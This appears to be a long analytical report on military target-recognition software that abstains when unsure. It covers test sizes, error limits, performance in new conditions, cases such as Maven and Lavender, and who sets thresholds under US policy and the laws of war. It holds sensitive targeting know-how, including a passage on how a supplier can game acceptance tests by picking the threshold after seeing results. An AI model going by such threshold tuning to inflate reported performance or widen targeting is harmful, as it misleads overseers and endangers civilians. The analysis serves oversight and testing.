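Two more clauses apply to the whole table. The first requires every limit to hold at the same thresholds, which the supplier fixes before the test. Otherwise, a supplier could demonstrate 99 percent accuracy at a strict setting and an 80 percent declaration rate at a loose one. The second lists the test conditions, such as the range of viewing angles, the image resolution, the number of looks, and how many vehicles stand in the open or under trees. Each limit should hold separately in open country and in woodland, since good results in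 open country could hide poor ones in woodland if the two were averaged.

### How large the test has to be

A system that makes no errors in a small test may still have a high error rate. If its true selective risk is r, the chance that n independent declarations contain no error is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below r, testers need enough declarations to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

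n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

An error limit of 1 percent requires 299 declarations without an error, and limits of 5 and 10 percent require 59 and 29. At a declaration rate of 70 percent, testers need about 428 objects to get 299 declarations on average. They will get slightly fewer about half the time, so about 450 objects is safer.

A good system can fail a test that allows no errors. The table shows larger tests that allow one or two errors and still support, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that the error rate is below 1 percent.

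| Errors allowed | Declarations needed | Test objects at a 70% declaration rate | Chance that a system with a true risk of 0.5% passes | Chance that a system with a true risk of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 428 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 676 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 898 | 39% | 97% |

A system with half the permitted error rate would fail the smallest test almost 80% of the time. A supplier that understands this will either ask for a larger test or aim for an error rate far below the limit, probably by declaring less often.

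If the buyer accepts only systems that pass every clause, the chance of accepting one that violates any particular limit stays at 5 percent or less, so the buyer does not need to tighten the individual tests. But the supplier's risk of rejection grows with each added clause. A system with a 74 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests has a 22 percent chance of passing them all.

The contract should also state whether a limit applies to the measured figure or to its confidence bound. With 428 test objects, a system has to declare about 316, or 74 percent, to show with 95 percent confidence that its true declaration rate is at least 70 percent. If the limit applies to the measured figure, 300 declarations are enough.

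### Rare classes

If the test range has ten launchers and the system labels all ten correctly, the result rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only an error rate above 26 percent. Showing that the system meets the model's 5 percent limit for true launchers takes 59 launchers that it declares without an error, or about 85 launchers in total at a 70 percent declaration rate. Few armed forces could put that many different launchers on a range. Photographing ten launchers from many angles does not solve the problem, because the images are not independent.

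The limit on the label "launcher" is even harder to verify, and adding launchers to the test does not help much, because the errors come from the other vehicles. When launchers are 2 percent of traffic and the system correctly labels 70 percent of them, it produces 14 correct "launcher" labels per 1,000 vehicles. To keep the risk below 5 percent, it can mislabel no more than about one in 1,330 other vehicles as a launcher. Verifying this with 95 percent confidence takes about 4,000 other vehicles with no false "launcher" labels. Testers who sampled traffic in its natural mix would need about the same number of vehicles to collect 59 "launcher" labels.

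A program that cannot afford such a test can accept a weaker limit for rare types and record the lower confidence. It can use simulated images if it first checks them against real ones. It can also keep the system from declaring "launcher" on its own and send every probable launcher to an analyst. At eight launchers an hour this adds little work, although the analyst must also review every false "launcher" label that the system would have declared.

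### Changing the threshold after the test

A test result applies only to the threshold used in the test. Suppose the system declares 300 of 428 objects without an error, and the unit later lowers the threshold so that the system declares 385. The system was less sure of the 85 added objects. If it mislabels ten of them, the selective risk is 2.6 percent, well above the 1 percent limit that the test supported.

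If the unit raises the threshold until the system declares only 200 of the 300 objects, the test still shows no errors, but 200 correct declarations support an error limit of 1.5 percent, not 1 percent. The risk probably fell, because the 200 objects have higher scores, but the test was too small to show it. The stricter setting also sends more cases to analysts and lowers the declaration rate from 70 to 47 percent, which violates the model requirement.

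A supplier can get around the test more subtly by choosing the threshold after seeing the results. If the highest-scoring error has a score of 0.81, a threshold of 0.82 removes every error from the record. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure for guaranteed thresholds corrects for this. Under that correction, a supplier that may choose among ten thresholds would need 528 declarations without an error, instead of 299, to support a 1 percent error limit. At a 70 percent declaration rate, the test would need about 755 objects.

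If the system records a score and a provisional label for every object, including those on which it abstains, testers can calculate the selective risk and declaration rate at any threshold without flying the test again. The contract can define a permitted range of thresholds and require the system to meet the accuracy limits across that range. If the supplier has used the recorded results to adjust the software, the next test needs new images.

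### What official guidance covers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It lists accuracy, precision, recall and robustness against adversarial inputs as examples of performance measures for an AI model, but not declaration rate. It describes accuracy as how often a system correctly performs its assigned tasks, a description that does not specify how to count an abstention.

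Precision and recall come close to the pair that a requirement needs. Precision for the label "launcher" is the share of those labels that are correct, or 1 minus the selective risk for that label. Recall is the share of all launchers that get the label "launcher", so a system that declares only the easiest tenth of cases has low recall. But abstentions and wrong labels lower recall equally. If one system labels 70 of 100 launchers correctly and abstains on the other 30, while another labels the same 70 correctly and calls the other 30 trucks, both have a recall of 70 percent. The wrong labels lower the precision of "truck", but only by about 3 points if the system also labels 900 trucks correctly. A separate declaration rate for launchers distinguishes the two systems, because it is 70 percent for the first and 100 percent for the second.

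Other parts of the manual support the model requirement more directly. Testers must have an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. This set must include unfamiliar examples as well as ones like the training data, which gives testers a basis for measuring how a recognizer handles unlisted vehicles. The manual also calls for evaluating the AI model together with its operators, who should include the people who receive deferred cases. However, the "workload" it tells testers to measure is the amount of work the system can handle, so a program has to add its own measure of the analysts' workload.

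The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, so most recognizers in published tests fall within its scope. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Deferral rules that learn by trial and error, such as the fatigue-aware rule, therefore fall outside its scope, as do large language models that help process targets.

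The developmental test guidebooks cover the earlier stage, when engineers are still working on a system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) tells test teams to check that a requirement is testable both in principle and by a workable test program. The selective risk of the "launcher" label, for example, can be calculated in principle, but a program that cannot collect images of 4,000 other vehicles cannot demonstrate that the risk is below 5 percent.

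The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) describes requirements for autonomous behavior as often "too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". It covers systems that act physically on their own and leaves out decision aids that do not. The same recognizer could therefore be covered aboard an autonomous drone but not on an analyst's screen, though limiting abstentions matters at least as much on the screen, where each one takes up an analyst's time.

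In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the office that issued the manual and ordered an end to the military's joint process for approving requirements. A program office should therefore check which guidance still applies before citing it. Writing the limits, denominators and test conditions into the contract protects the buyer if the guidance changes.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advises program offices to keep revising their key measures with testers and operators, because technical performance may not correspond directly to performance in operations. For a recognizer that abstains, analysts could work through a simulated queue at several declaration rates before the office sets the minimum rate. The office would then know how many deferred cases its analysts can resolve accurately in an hour, instead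 of assuming that each takes two minutes.

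## Changes in the abstention rate between test range and theater

A contract can fix a recognizer's threshold, but the data the recognizer meets in use can still differ from the data it was tested on. This difference is called distribution shift. For a recognizer that abstains, it has three main sources. Snow, dust, a new sensor or a steeper viewing angle can change the images. The proportions of hostile, friendly and civilian objects can change. The analysts who handle the withheld cases can also change, and the new ones may be better or worse than those in the test.

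### Tracing each change through a fixed threshold

Suppose a recognizer examines 500 hostile and 500 friendly vehicles on a test range. It labels 76 percent of each group correctly, mislabels 4 percent and gives no label to the other 20 percent. Analysts label 90 percent of the unlabeled vehicles correctly. Each row of the table changes one thing and keeps the threshold fixed. The figures are invented.

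| Change | Abstention rate | Selective risk | Share of "hostile" labels that are wrong | Correct labels per 1,000 vehicles, analysts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (test range) | 20% | 5% | 5% | 940 |
| Haze lowers the scores | 40% | 5% | 5% | 930 |
| A new viewing angle causes errors but leaves the scores high | 20% | 40% | 40% | 660 |
| Only 2 percent of vehicles are hostile | 20% | 5% | 72% | 940 |
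| Less accurate analysts | 20% | 5% | 5% | 900 |

Only the haze changes the abstention rate, and it doubles the number of deferred cases. Analysts who were busy 80 percent of the time now have more work than they can finish. The figure of 930 is based on the assumption that they finish it anyway and that haze does not affect their own accuracy.

The new viewing angle does far more harm. Eight times as many of the recognizer's labels are wrong, but it issues as many labels as before, with the same scores, so the unit gets no warning.

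When the mix changes, the abstention rate stays at 20 percent because the recognizer withholds the same share of each group. It now labels about 15 hostile and 39 friendly vehicles "hostile". Updating the prior, as Ralston's thresholds do when the friendly share rises, would remove most of the wrong "hostile" labels. If the scores follow bell curves, the update cuts the share of "hostile" labels that are wrong from 72 to about 10 percent. It also cuts the abstention rate from 20 to about 2 percent, because most vehicles are now easy to call friendly. However, the recognizer then labels 9 of the 20 hostile vehicles "friendly". A correct adjustment can therefore cause a sharp fall in abstentions.

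New analysts cannot change the recognizer's output. If they get 70 percent of the deferred cases right instead of 90, the drop in accuracy shows up only in the final labels. If they are accurate but need three minutes per case instead of two, the queue overflows even though the abstention rate has not changed.

### The Air Force test described in 2021

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a military example of confident failure. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor that viewed the ground from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe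 about 25 percent of the time" on the second set, while its reported confidence was 90 percent.

With Chow's threshold at 0.8, the system declares a label with a score of 0.9. If all the scores were near 0.9, it would have declared nearly every label, and about 75 of every 100 declared labels would have been wrong, compared with the 10 expected from the scores. A commander who saw only the declaration rate would have thought the system was doing well.

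The evidence is one official's spoken remarks. Defense One cites no test report and does not give the number of images or explain whether a missed missile counted as an error. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from the account which caused the drop. Air Force Times later placed the 25 percent "in real conditions", although Defense One describes a test. Simpson blamed the training data. The viewing-angle check suggested by Shaya's results would probably have flagged the second set before anyone looked at a score.

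### Maven outside the desert

In an early milestone for AI targeting, soldiers on an Army training range struck a tank that an AI program had located and identified. Less than four years later, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), Maven's algorithms were locating rocket launchers in Yemen. Most of the public figures on how well Maven handles the move from training range to theater come from one reporter, Katrina Manson, in her 2024 Bloomberg story and 2026 book.

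*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg story, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. It also says that the training data emphasized deserts and that the success rate drops in other environments. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) gives the 60 percent figure only for identifying a tank in good weather, and reports 30 percent in snow.

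Neither account explains what happened to the tanks that Maven failed to identify. Analysts would receive 40 of every 100 tanks in good weather and 70 in snow if Maven withheld a label on all of those it failed to identify, but none if it mislabeled them all. The drop from 60 to 30 percent fits either failure, and a unit would need to respond to them in opposite ways. The 84 percent figure for people is reported without weather conditions, so the gap between soldier and software in snow is also unknown.

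*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rates fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the algorithms had trouble with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of the book, reports that special operators in Somalia, where Maven was first used, found the software useless and disconnected it. The models later helped at times, but more than half of their detections were wrong. Trajectory Magazine reported that in the same early period the algorithm was right about 80 percent of the time after a week. The two figures may measure different things, since a recognizer can label most real vehicles correctly and still produce mostly false detections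 in empty scrubland.

### Refused images in Thai clinics

The best-documented case of frequent abstention comes from medicine. Google built a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and in the laboratory its accuracy was comparable to that of specialists. In a study published in 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google examined its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the system abstained from grading 393 of them, or 21 percent.

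The system checked image quality before classifying, so a blurred or dark image received no grade even if the classifier could have made a strong prediction. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that they could not darken. They were frustrated that the system refused some images that looked readable to them. A refusal also sent the patient to a specialist at another facility, which could mean a long trip and a day off work.

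Everyone in those clinics could see the problem because the screen showed it each time. The check probably prevented some wrong grades, although we can't tell how many from the refusal count. A clinic with a room it can darken could also remove part of the cause. A drone crew cannot clear snow from a tank, and a military recognizer with the same strict check might refuse far more than a fifth of its images.

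### Whether confidence falls when evidence does

The field cases do not show how often confidence scores fall when images get worse. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested this under controlled conditions. Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model saw up to 18 frames per video and reported a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. Ortiz then repeated the questions with only six frames and the same confidence thresholds.

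| Threshold | Frames | Declaration rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| None | 6 | not reported | 27.4% |
| 0.625 | 18 | 87.7% | 17.9% |
| 0.625 | 6 | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| 0.71 | 18 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.71 | 6 | 53.7% | 9.3% |

Selective risk stayed almost the same at both thresholds, but the loss of evidence led to more abstentions. At the 0.71 threshold, the number of withheld questions rose from 109 to 139, leaving 28 percent more for whoever handles them.

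Ortiz is more pessimistic about the experiment because the model lost two-thirds of its frames while its average confidence fell by only 3.3 percent, from 0.832 to 0.804. But the drop in confidence should be compared with the drop in accuracy, which was about four percentage points when the model answered everything. Many questions need only one good frame, so confidence had no reason to fall by two-thirds. The first half of his experiment is therefore fairly encouraging about using the threshold to control error.

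His other measure of confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer when asked for a single letter, is more worrying. With six frames spread over the video, accuracy fell from 82.4 to 81.3 percent, a difference of about three questions, while the average probability rose from 0.871 to 0.876. When the six frames came only from the first half of the video, accuracy fell to 77.3 percent but the average probability fell only to 0.861. Confidence then exceeded accuracy by 8.8 points, up from an initial 4.7. A unit that set its threshold on this score would receive more wrong labels with almost no rise in abstentions.

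The same model therefore gave two scores on the same questions, one that responded to missing evidence and one that barely did. Testers should try candidate scores on deliberately degraded images as well as clean ones before choosing between them. Ortiz tested one model on everyday videos, and the shift he tested was mild compared with a change from desert to jungle. The only other degradation he tried was heavier image compression, which hardly affected the results.

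### Monitoring without ground truth

A unit in theater can count the recognizer's abstentions even when it never learns what the vehicles were. Suppose the test predicts that the recognizer will withhold 10 percent of 1,200 detections an hour. If detections are independent, chance alone will rarely move the hourly count outside the range of about 89 to 151, so a count outside that range means that something has changed.

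Detections come in groups, however. If vehicles travel in columns of ten and the recognizer treats all the vehicles in a column alike, the range widens to between 21 and 219. Five analysts who spend two minutes on each case are overloaded at 150 cases, well before the count passes 219 and sets off the alarm. A unit should base its limits on the variation between past flights instead of the textbook formula, and it should set a separate alarm for workload.

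The abstention rate rises in haze, snow and other conditions that lower the scores, so a unit can use it to detect them. Splitting the rate by cause helps the unit decide what to do. A rise in novelty rejections suggests new vehicle types or a new viewing angle, while a rise in ambiguity rejections suggests poorer images. A unit that sends analysts a fixed number of cases each hour has no abstention rate to watch, so it should track the score of the last case it deferred.

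Counting labels can reveal a new mix of objects. The recognizer in the first table labels 76 percent of hostile vehicles and 4 percent of friendly ones "hostile". If h is the hostile share of the traffic, the share of vehicles that get the label is

0.04 + 0.72 h

On the range, where h is 0.5, this is 40 percent. If the figure in theater is 5.4 percent, h is about 0.02, and the unit can update its prior without independently identifying any vehicles. With 1,000 vehicles, the estimate of h is rough, ranging from 0 to 0.04. It also assumes that the 76 and 4 percent still hold, so a simultaneous change in the images would make it unreliable.

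None of these checks would detect the new viewing angle, because the abstention rate, scores and label counts all match those from the test range. In that row of the table, the recognizer labels 48 percent of hostile vehicles and 32 percent of friendly ones "hostile", which again gives 40 percent overall. Averaging the scores of declared labels, a common way to estimate accuracy without ground truth, would also have failed in the Air Force test, giving an estimate of 90 percent.

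To catch this failure, the unit needs information that does not pass through the recognizer. The sensor's own record of angle, range and resolution is the easiest to obtain, and a different sensor on the same vehicle can also help. Analysts can also label the random sample of declared images that a learned deferral rule requires, and the unit can compare their labels with the recognizer's. If the recognizer is right 95 percent of the time and an analyst 90 percent, and their errors are independent, they agree on 86 percent of two-class images. If the recognizer's accuracy falls to 60 percent, they agree on 58 percent. In a sample of 16 images a day, disagreements would rise from about two to seven. This check fails if the same snow causes both to mislabel the same images.

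### Recalibrating in theater

A unit that knows its system's confidence scores are wrong can correct them with labeled local images. Ortiz cites a large 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which found that corrections fitted before a shift in the data fell short after it, so the images have to come from the theater. In that study, averages of several separately trained networks stayed better calibrated.

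Testers can find a gross failure with very few images. If a recognizer really is 90 percent accurate, the chance that it gets five or fewer of ten labels right is about 1 in 600. A recognizer with a true accuracy of 25 percent will do that badly 98 percent of the time. Separate overhead photographs of ten known missiles would almost certainly have exposed the problem that Simpson described. Smaller failures take more images to detect. For an 80 percent chance of noticing that selective risk has doubled from 5 to 10 percent, testers need about 150 declared labels that they can verify.

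Known objects are scarce in enemy territory, but a unit knows where its own vehicles are. It can fly the sensor over its trucks and tanks in the local snow or dust, and over captured equipment if it has any. The unit learns how the conditions affect recognition of those vehicles, but it learns less about enemy launchers, which may be the class that matters most.

Recalibration also cannot restore lost accuracy. If labels with a score of 0.9 are right 25 percent of the time, recalibration lowers their score to 0.25, and a threshold of 0.8 then withholds all of them. This is much safer than issuing confident errors, but analysts must now handle every withheld case, and only better software or a better sensor will reduce their load.

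Improving the software usually requires retraining it. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that in early 2022 Maven "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". Staff gathered more satellite images, used the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training material, and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight. By May, Kraus writes, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing points of interest to the Ukrainians, with a record of 267 in a day. Neither account gives the error rate before or after retraining, so this count doesn't show whether retraining reduced errors.

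Labeling new images can take longer than training on them. One algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At two minutes an image, labeling them would take 333 hours from the analysts who also handle the deferred cases. Images of a tank column on a winter road are also a narrow sample, and a model trained on them could fail again when the tanks move into summer woodland. Each retrained version needs a new threshold and new testing, because the old test results are for a different version.

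### When the analysts' skill changes

A deferral rule trained on one team's strengths will keep sending cases to suit that team after it has left. Skill also drifts within a shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the rate of correctly clearing healthy scans fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning.

The deferral rule has a memory, and for each image it receives the image and whether the person was right on the last deferred case whose outcome is known. It was tested with accuracy curves from three people who had labeled everyday photographs. For the person whose accuracy fell most sharply, the combined system was right 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent for a rule that ignored time. For the steadiest of the three, the gain was 0.9 percentage points. Gains were similar in a replay of the 200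 answers each person had actually given, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

Most of the benefit came from learning in advance when in a session each person's performance tends to drop. Withholding all feedback on the person's answers cost at most 0.36 points. This suits a military unit, which seldom learns whether its analysts were right, but it applies only while the same people follow the same pattern. Feedback mattered more when the simulated person departed from that pattern, but it added only about half a point in the case the researchers highlight, an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy. A newly arrived team has no learned pattern, and its first weeks are when a unit most needs to know how good the team is.

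Mou and colleagues also point out that a system that rarely defers to someone cannot detect when that person's performance recovers. If analysts do badly in their first month in theater, the rule will send them fewer cases, leaving little evidence of any later improvement. Sending them an occasional case regardless would fix this, though some labels would be worse in the meantime. The researchers also warn that a running record of each person's errors could be used to monitor employees, which might lead analysts to avoid risky calls.

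A simpler precaution is to test each incoming team on images of known vehicles, chosen from the kind the recognizer defers. Suppose the outgoing analysts were right 90 percent of the time. If the unit gives each newcomer 20 images and investigates anyone who gets 15 or fewer right, it will investigate about 4 percent of analysts who are as good as their predecessors and 76 percent of those who are right only 70 percent of the time. If the whole team is right only about 70 percent of the time, deferred images will be misidentified more often, and the unit should lower Chow's threshold to match.

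## Who sets the abstention threshold

Someone has to choose the score below which a recognizer abstains. The engineers who build the system, the program office that buys it and the commander who uses it each have part of the information this choice requires. Published US policy does not clearly assign the choice to any of them.

### What each candidate knows

Engineers know the risk-coverage curve. In the example of 1,000 objects, they can tell a commander that the system will label only 400 objects at 99 percent accuracy, but 800 at 95 percent. They also know whether the scores are calibrated, and if they are not, a threshold of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. Many bad thresholds are technical mistakes, which engineers are most likely to notice.

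However, the curve doesn't show which trade is worth making. Going from 600 declarations to 800 adds 172 correct labels and 28 wrong ones. If some of the 28 are friendly vehicles labeled "hostile", the value of the trade depends on how much worse it is to kill a friendly crew than to miss a launcher. Engineers who set the threshold would be building that moral judgment into the software, with no special knowledge of the question and no authority to decide it. A developer who leaves the threshold at its default also makes such a judgment. A two-class system with a threshold of 0.5, a common software default, never abstains, which amounts to treating an abstention as at least half as bad as an error.

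A program office knows which settings the testers tried, under what conditions, and what the supplier promised. The test results apply only to those settings, so lowering the threshold afterward invalidates them. The office is also far from the fighting and under no immediate pressure to find targets. Its performance figures already shape the software. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), training can repeat until the model reaches the figures set in the requirements process.

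But the office makes its decisions years before anyone uses the system. As Ralston's example showed, the likelihood ratio needed for a "hostile" label can rise steeply within days of a successful air campaign, and no office could have known the date of that change in advance to put it in a contract.

A commander knows the mission, the mix of objects in the area, how many analysts are on duty and how much harm is acceptable. Commanders also decide whether to attack, and they answer for the result. But they may lower the threshold when their superiors want more targets. They also learn about some errors much sooner than others, because a missed launcher may fire on their base that night, while no one may ever discover that a truck was mislabeled.

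Ralston separates costs from sensor performance, so engineers can supply the likelihood ratios and commanders can supply the costs.

### Weapons control status

Air defense commanders have long set a rule of this kind through weapons control status, a standing order that tells crews when they may fire at aircraft. US doctrine has three settings, which differ mainly in how crews treat aircraft they can't identify. The last column shows how each setting applies to Ralston's 900 friendly and 100 hostile aircraft if his "hostile" and "friend" labels count as positive identification.

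| Status | Crews may fire at | Rule for unknown aircraft | Aircraft exposed to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Attackers, or a target that a commander formally orders them to engage | Leave them alone, like identified enemies | None without an attack or an order |
| Tight | Aircraft positively identified as hostile | Leave them alone and keep looking | 0.5 friendly, 13 hostile |
| Free | Any aircraft not positively identified as friendly | Fire if the other rules allow it | 106 friendly, 91 hostile |

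Moving from weapons tight to weapons free lowers the likelihood ratio needed for firing from 81 to 0.9. This would be disastrous in a mostly friendly sky. If the mix were reversed, with 900 hostile and 100 friendly aircraft, the same sensor readings would expose 822 hostile and 12 friendly aircraft to fire. A commander who declares weapons free is therefore judging that few friendly or civilian aircraft are in the area, usually after making sure they stay out.

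A weapons control status order is easy to understand and trace. Crews know the three statuses (weapons hold, weapons tight and weapons free), and a commander can set different ones for airplanes, helicopters and drones. The area air defense commander normally holds the authority to set the status and can delegate it. A subordinate commander can generally impose a stricter status than the one ordered, but needs permission for a looser one.

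A recognizer's threshold can undermine this system, because a commander who controls the weapons control status but not the threshold controls only part of the decision to fire. Under weapons tight, crews may fire only at aircraft identified as hostile, and the threshold determines which aircraft receive that label. If a technician lowers the required likelihood ratio in Ralston's example from 81 to 9, the status is still "tight", but the recognizer labels 14 friendly aircraft "hostile" instead of 0.5.

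### The legal floor

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, limits how an attacker may act when a recognition system abstains. Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A unit bound by these rules cannot treat the system's failure to identify a person as a reason to fire.

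The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. A recognizer's posterior never reaches 1, so if any doubt were enough, nobody could attack based on its label. Courts and governments have read the rule less strictly. In the 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonable person in the attacker's position would have believed that the target was a combatant. The United Kingdom declared when it ratified the protocol that the presumption applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the duty to protect troops.

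The US position has moved closer to the treaty. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* originally said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The word "indicates" does not specify a level of confidence, so two commanders could apply the manual in good faith with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.95.

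Rules of engagement, the orders governing when and how force may be used, are often more specific. The card that US land forces carried into Iraq in 2003 required positive identification before firing, defined as reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one. A soldier who lacked it had to contact the next higher commander. This is a deferral rule that specifies who receives the case but gives no numerical threshold. The stricter "near certainty" standard once used in Somalia also had no number.

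These standards apply to each attack, so a recognizer's average accuracy cannot satisfy them. In the worked example, a system with an overall selective risk of 5 percent declares 200 labels that are wrong 14 percent of the time. If a commander's lawyers take reasonable certainty to mean 90 percent, those labels fall short even though the system as a whole passes. The standards also cover all the information a commander has, so a label with a score of 0.95 is not enough by itself if an aid convoy is due on the same road.

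The presumption also conflicts with Ralston's formula, in which a more dangerous target lowers the threshold. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt is considered a civilian, whether the suspected role is cook or missile commander. Some military lawyers argue that the law tolerates more doubt when the stakes are higher, and the British declaration leaves some room for this when troops are in danger. Under the article's plain text, though, a commander may lower the threshold when new evidence makes the target more likely to be military, but not simply because the target is valuable.

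Weapons free lets crews fire at unknown aircraft, which may seem to violate the presumption. It is easiest to defend when the commander has other evidence about those aircraft, such as closed airspace and an approach from enemy territory. That evidence is missing over an ordinary civilian air route.

### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue revision

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator, which is in effect abstention or deferral. The directive does not specify a confidence level or who chooses one, but it requires combatant commanders to use each weapon consistently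 with its testing and certification.

The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions for officials but no major new limits on autonomous weapons, Breaking Defense reported. Its strictest reviews apply to weapons that select and engage targets on their own once someone activates them. A recognizer that only proposes labels on an analyst's screen is not such a weapon, even if the analyst accepts nearly all of the labels.

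Critics disagree about how much of the policy to change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software linking sensors to shooters should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring the recognizer's settings within the policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a narrower update that sharpens the existing categories, which people often confuse. The broader definition has the advantage of covering thresholds in the software that informs operators as well as those in the drone, but it would also subject many ordinary analysis tools to weapons reviews.

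The administration wanted a faster change. At a Senate hearing on May 19, 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. On June 5, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on September 3. News reports through mid-November give no sign that the Pentagon has published a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

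The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg story, quotes a new chapter on "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If AI did initiate actions, the threshold would matter more, because a declared label would start an engagement unless someone stopped it, whereas today a person must act on the label.

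### What Congress has proposed

Congress has not enacted a general rule on human authorization of strikes. The closest it has come is the Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defense authorization bill. The draft would prohibit lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That phrase comes from Directive 3000.09 and has never had a clear definition.

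Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the main requirements the committee approved. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The military must keep records of target selection data and logic, and a central repository would collect failures and near misses. None of these requirements mentions a confidence threshold, but a record of the "logic" behind a target would be incomplete without the threshold in use at the time.

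The number of recognizers such a law would cover depends on its definitions. One bill before the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement, while Directive 3000.09 uses "select and engage". Because the bill uses "or", it would cover a weapon that identifies targets by itself and then waits for permission to fire.

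The committee's text would write the existing directive into law. If enacted, it would effectively override the part of NSPM-11 that could loosen human involvement, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. As of November 17, the House had passed its own bill, the Senate had not taken up the committee's, and staff were negotiating a compromise, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Both bills expire on January 3, 2027. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote much of the language on autonomy, is in line to chair the Senate committee after that, so the provisions may well return if they fail this year.

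### How officers reportedly moved Lavender's cutoff

The most detailed public account of people changing a threshold in wartime concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender used surveillance data to rate nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Lavender rates people instead of labeling objects in images, but its cutoff works like a recognizer's threshold. The system flagged only people above the cutoff as potential targets.

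According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent of them correct. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, and that the total kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. With a broad definition, the lists included police and civil defense workers. One officer said they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough highly rated targets, and that superiors kept demanding, "Bring us more targets."

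If this account is accurate, the 90 percent figure is weak evidence about the lists that followed. Suppose that the first cutoff flagged 20,000 people, 10 percent of them civilians, and that a lower one added 17,000 more, 30 percent of them civilians. About 19 percent of the whole list would then be civilians, but an officer relying on the original check would still believe the figure was 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but the risk-coverage curve does predict a higher error rate at a lower cutoff.

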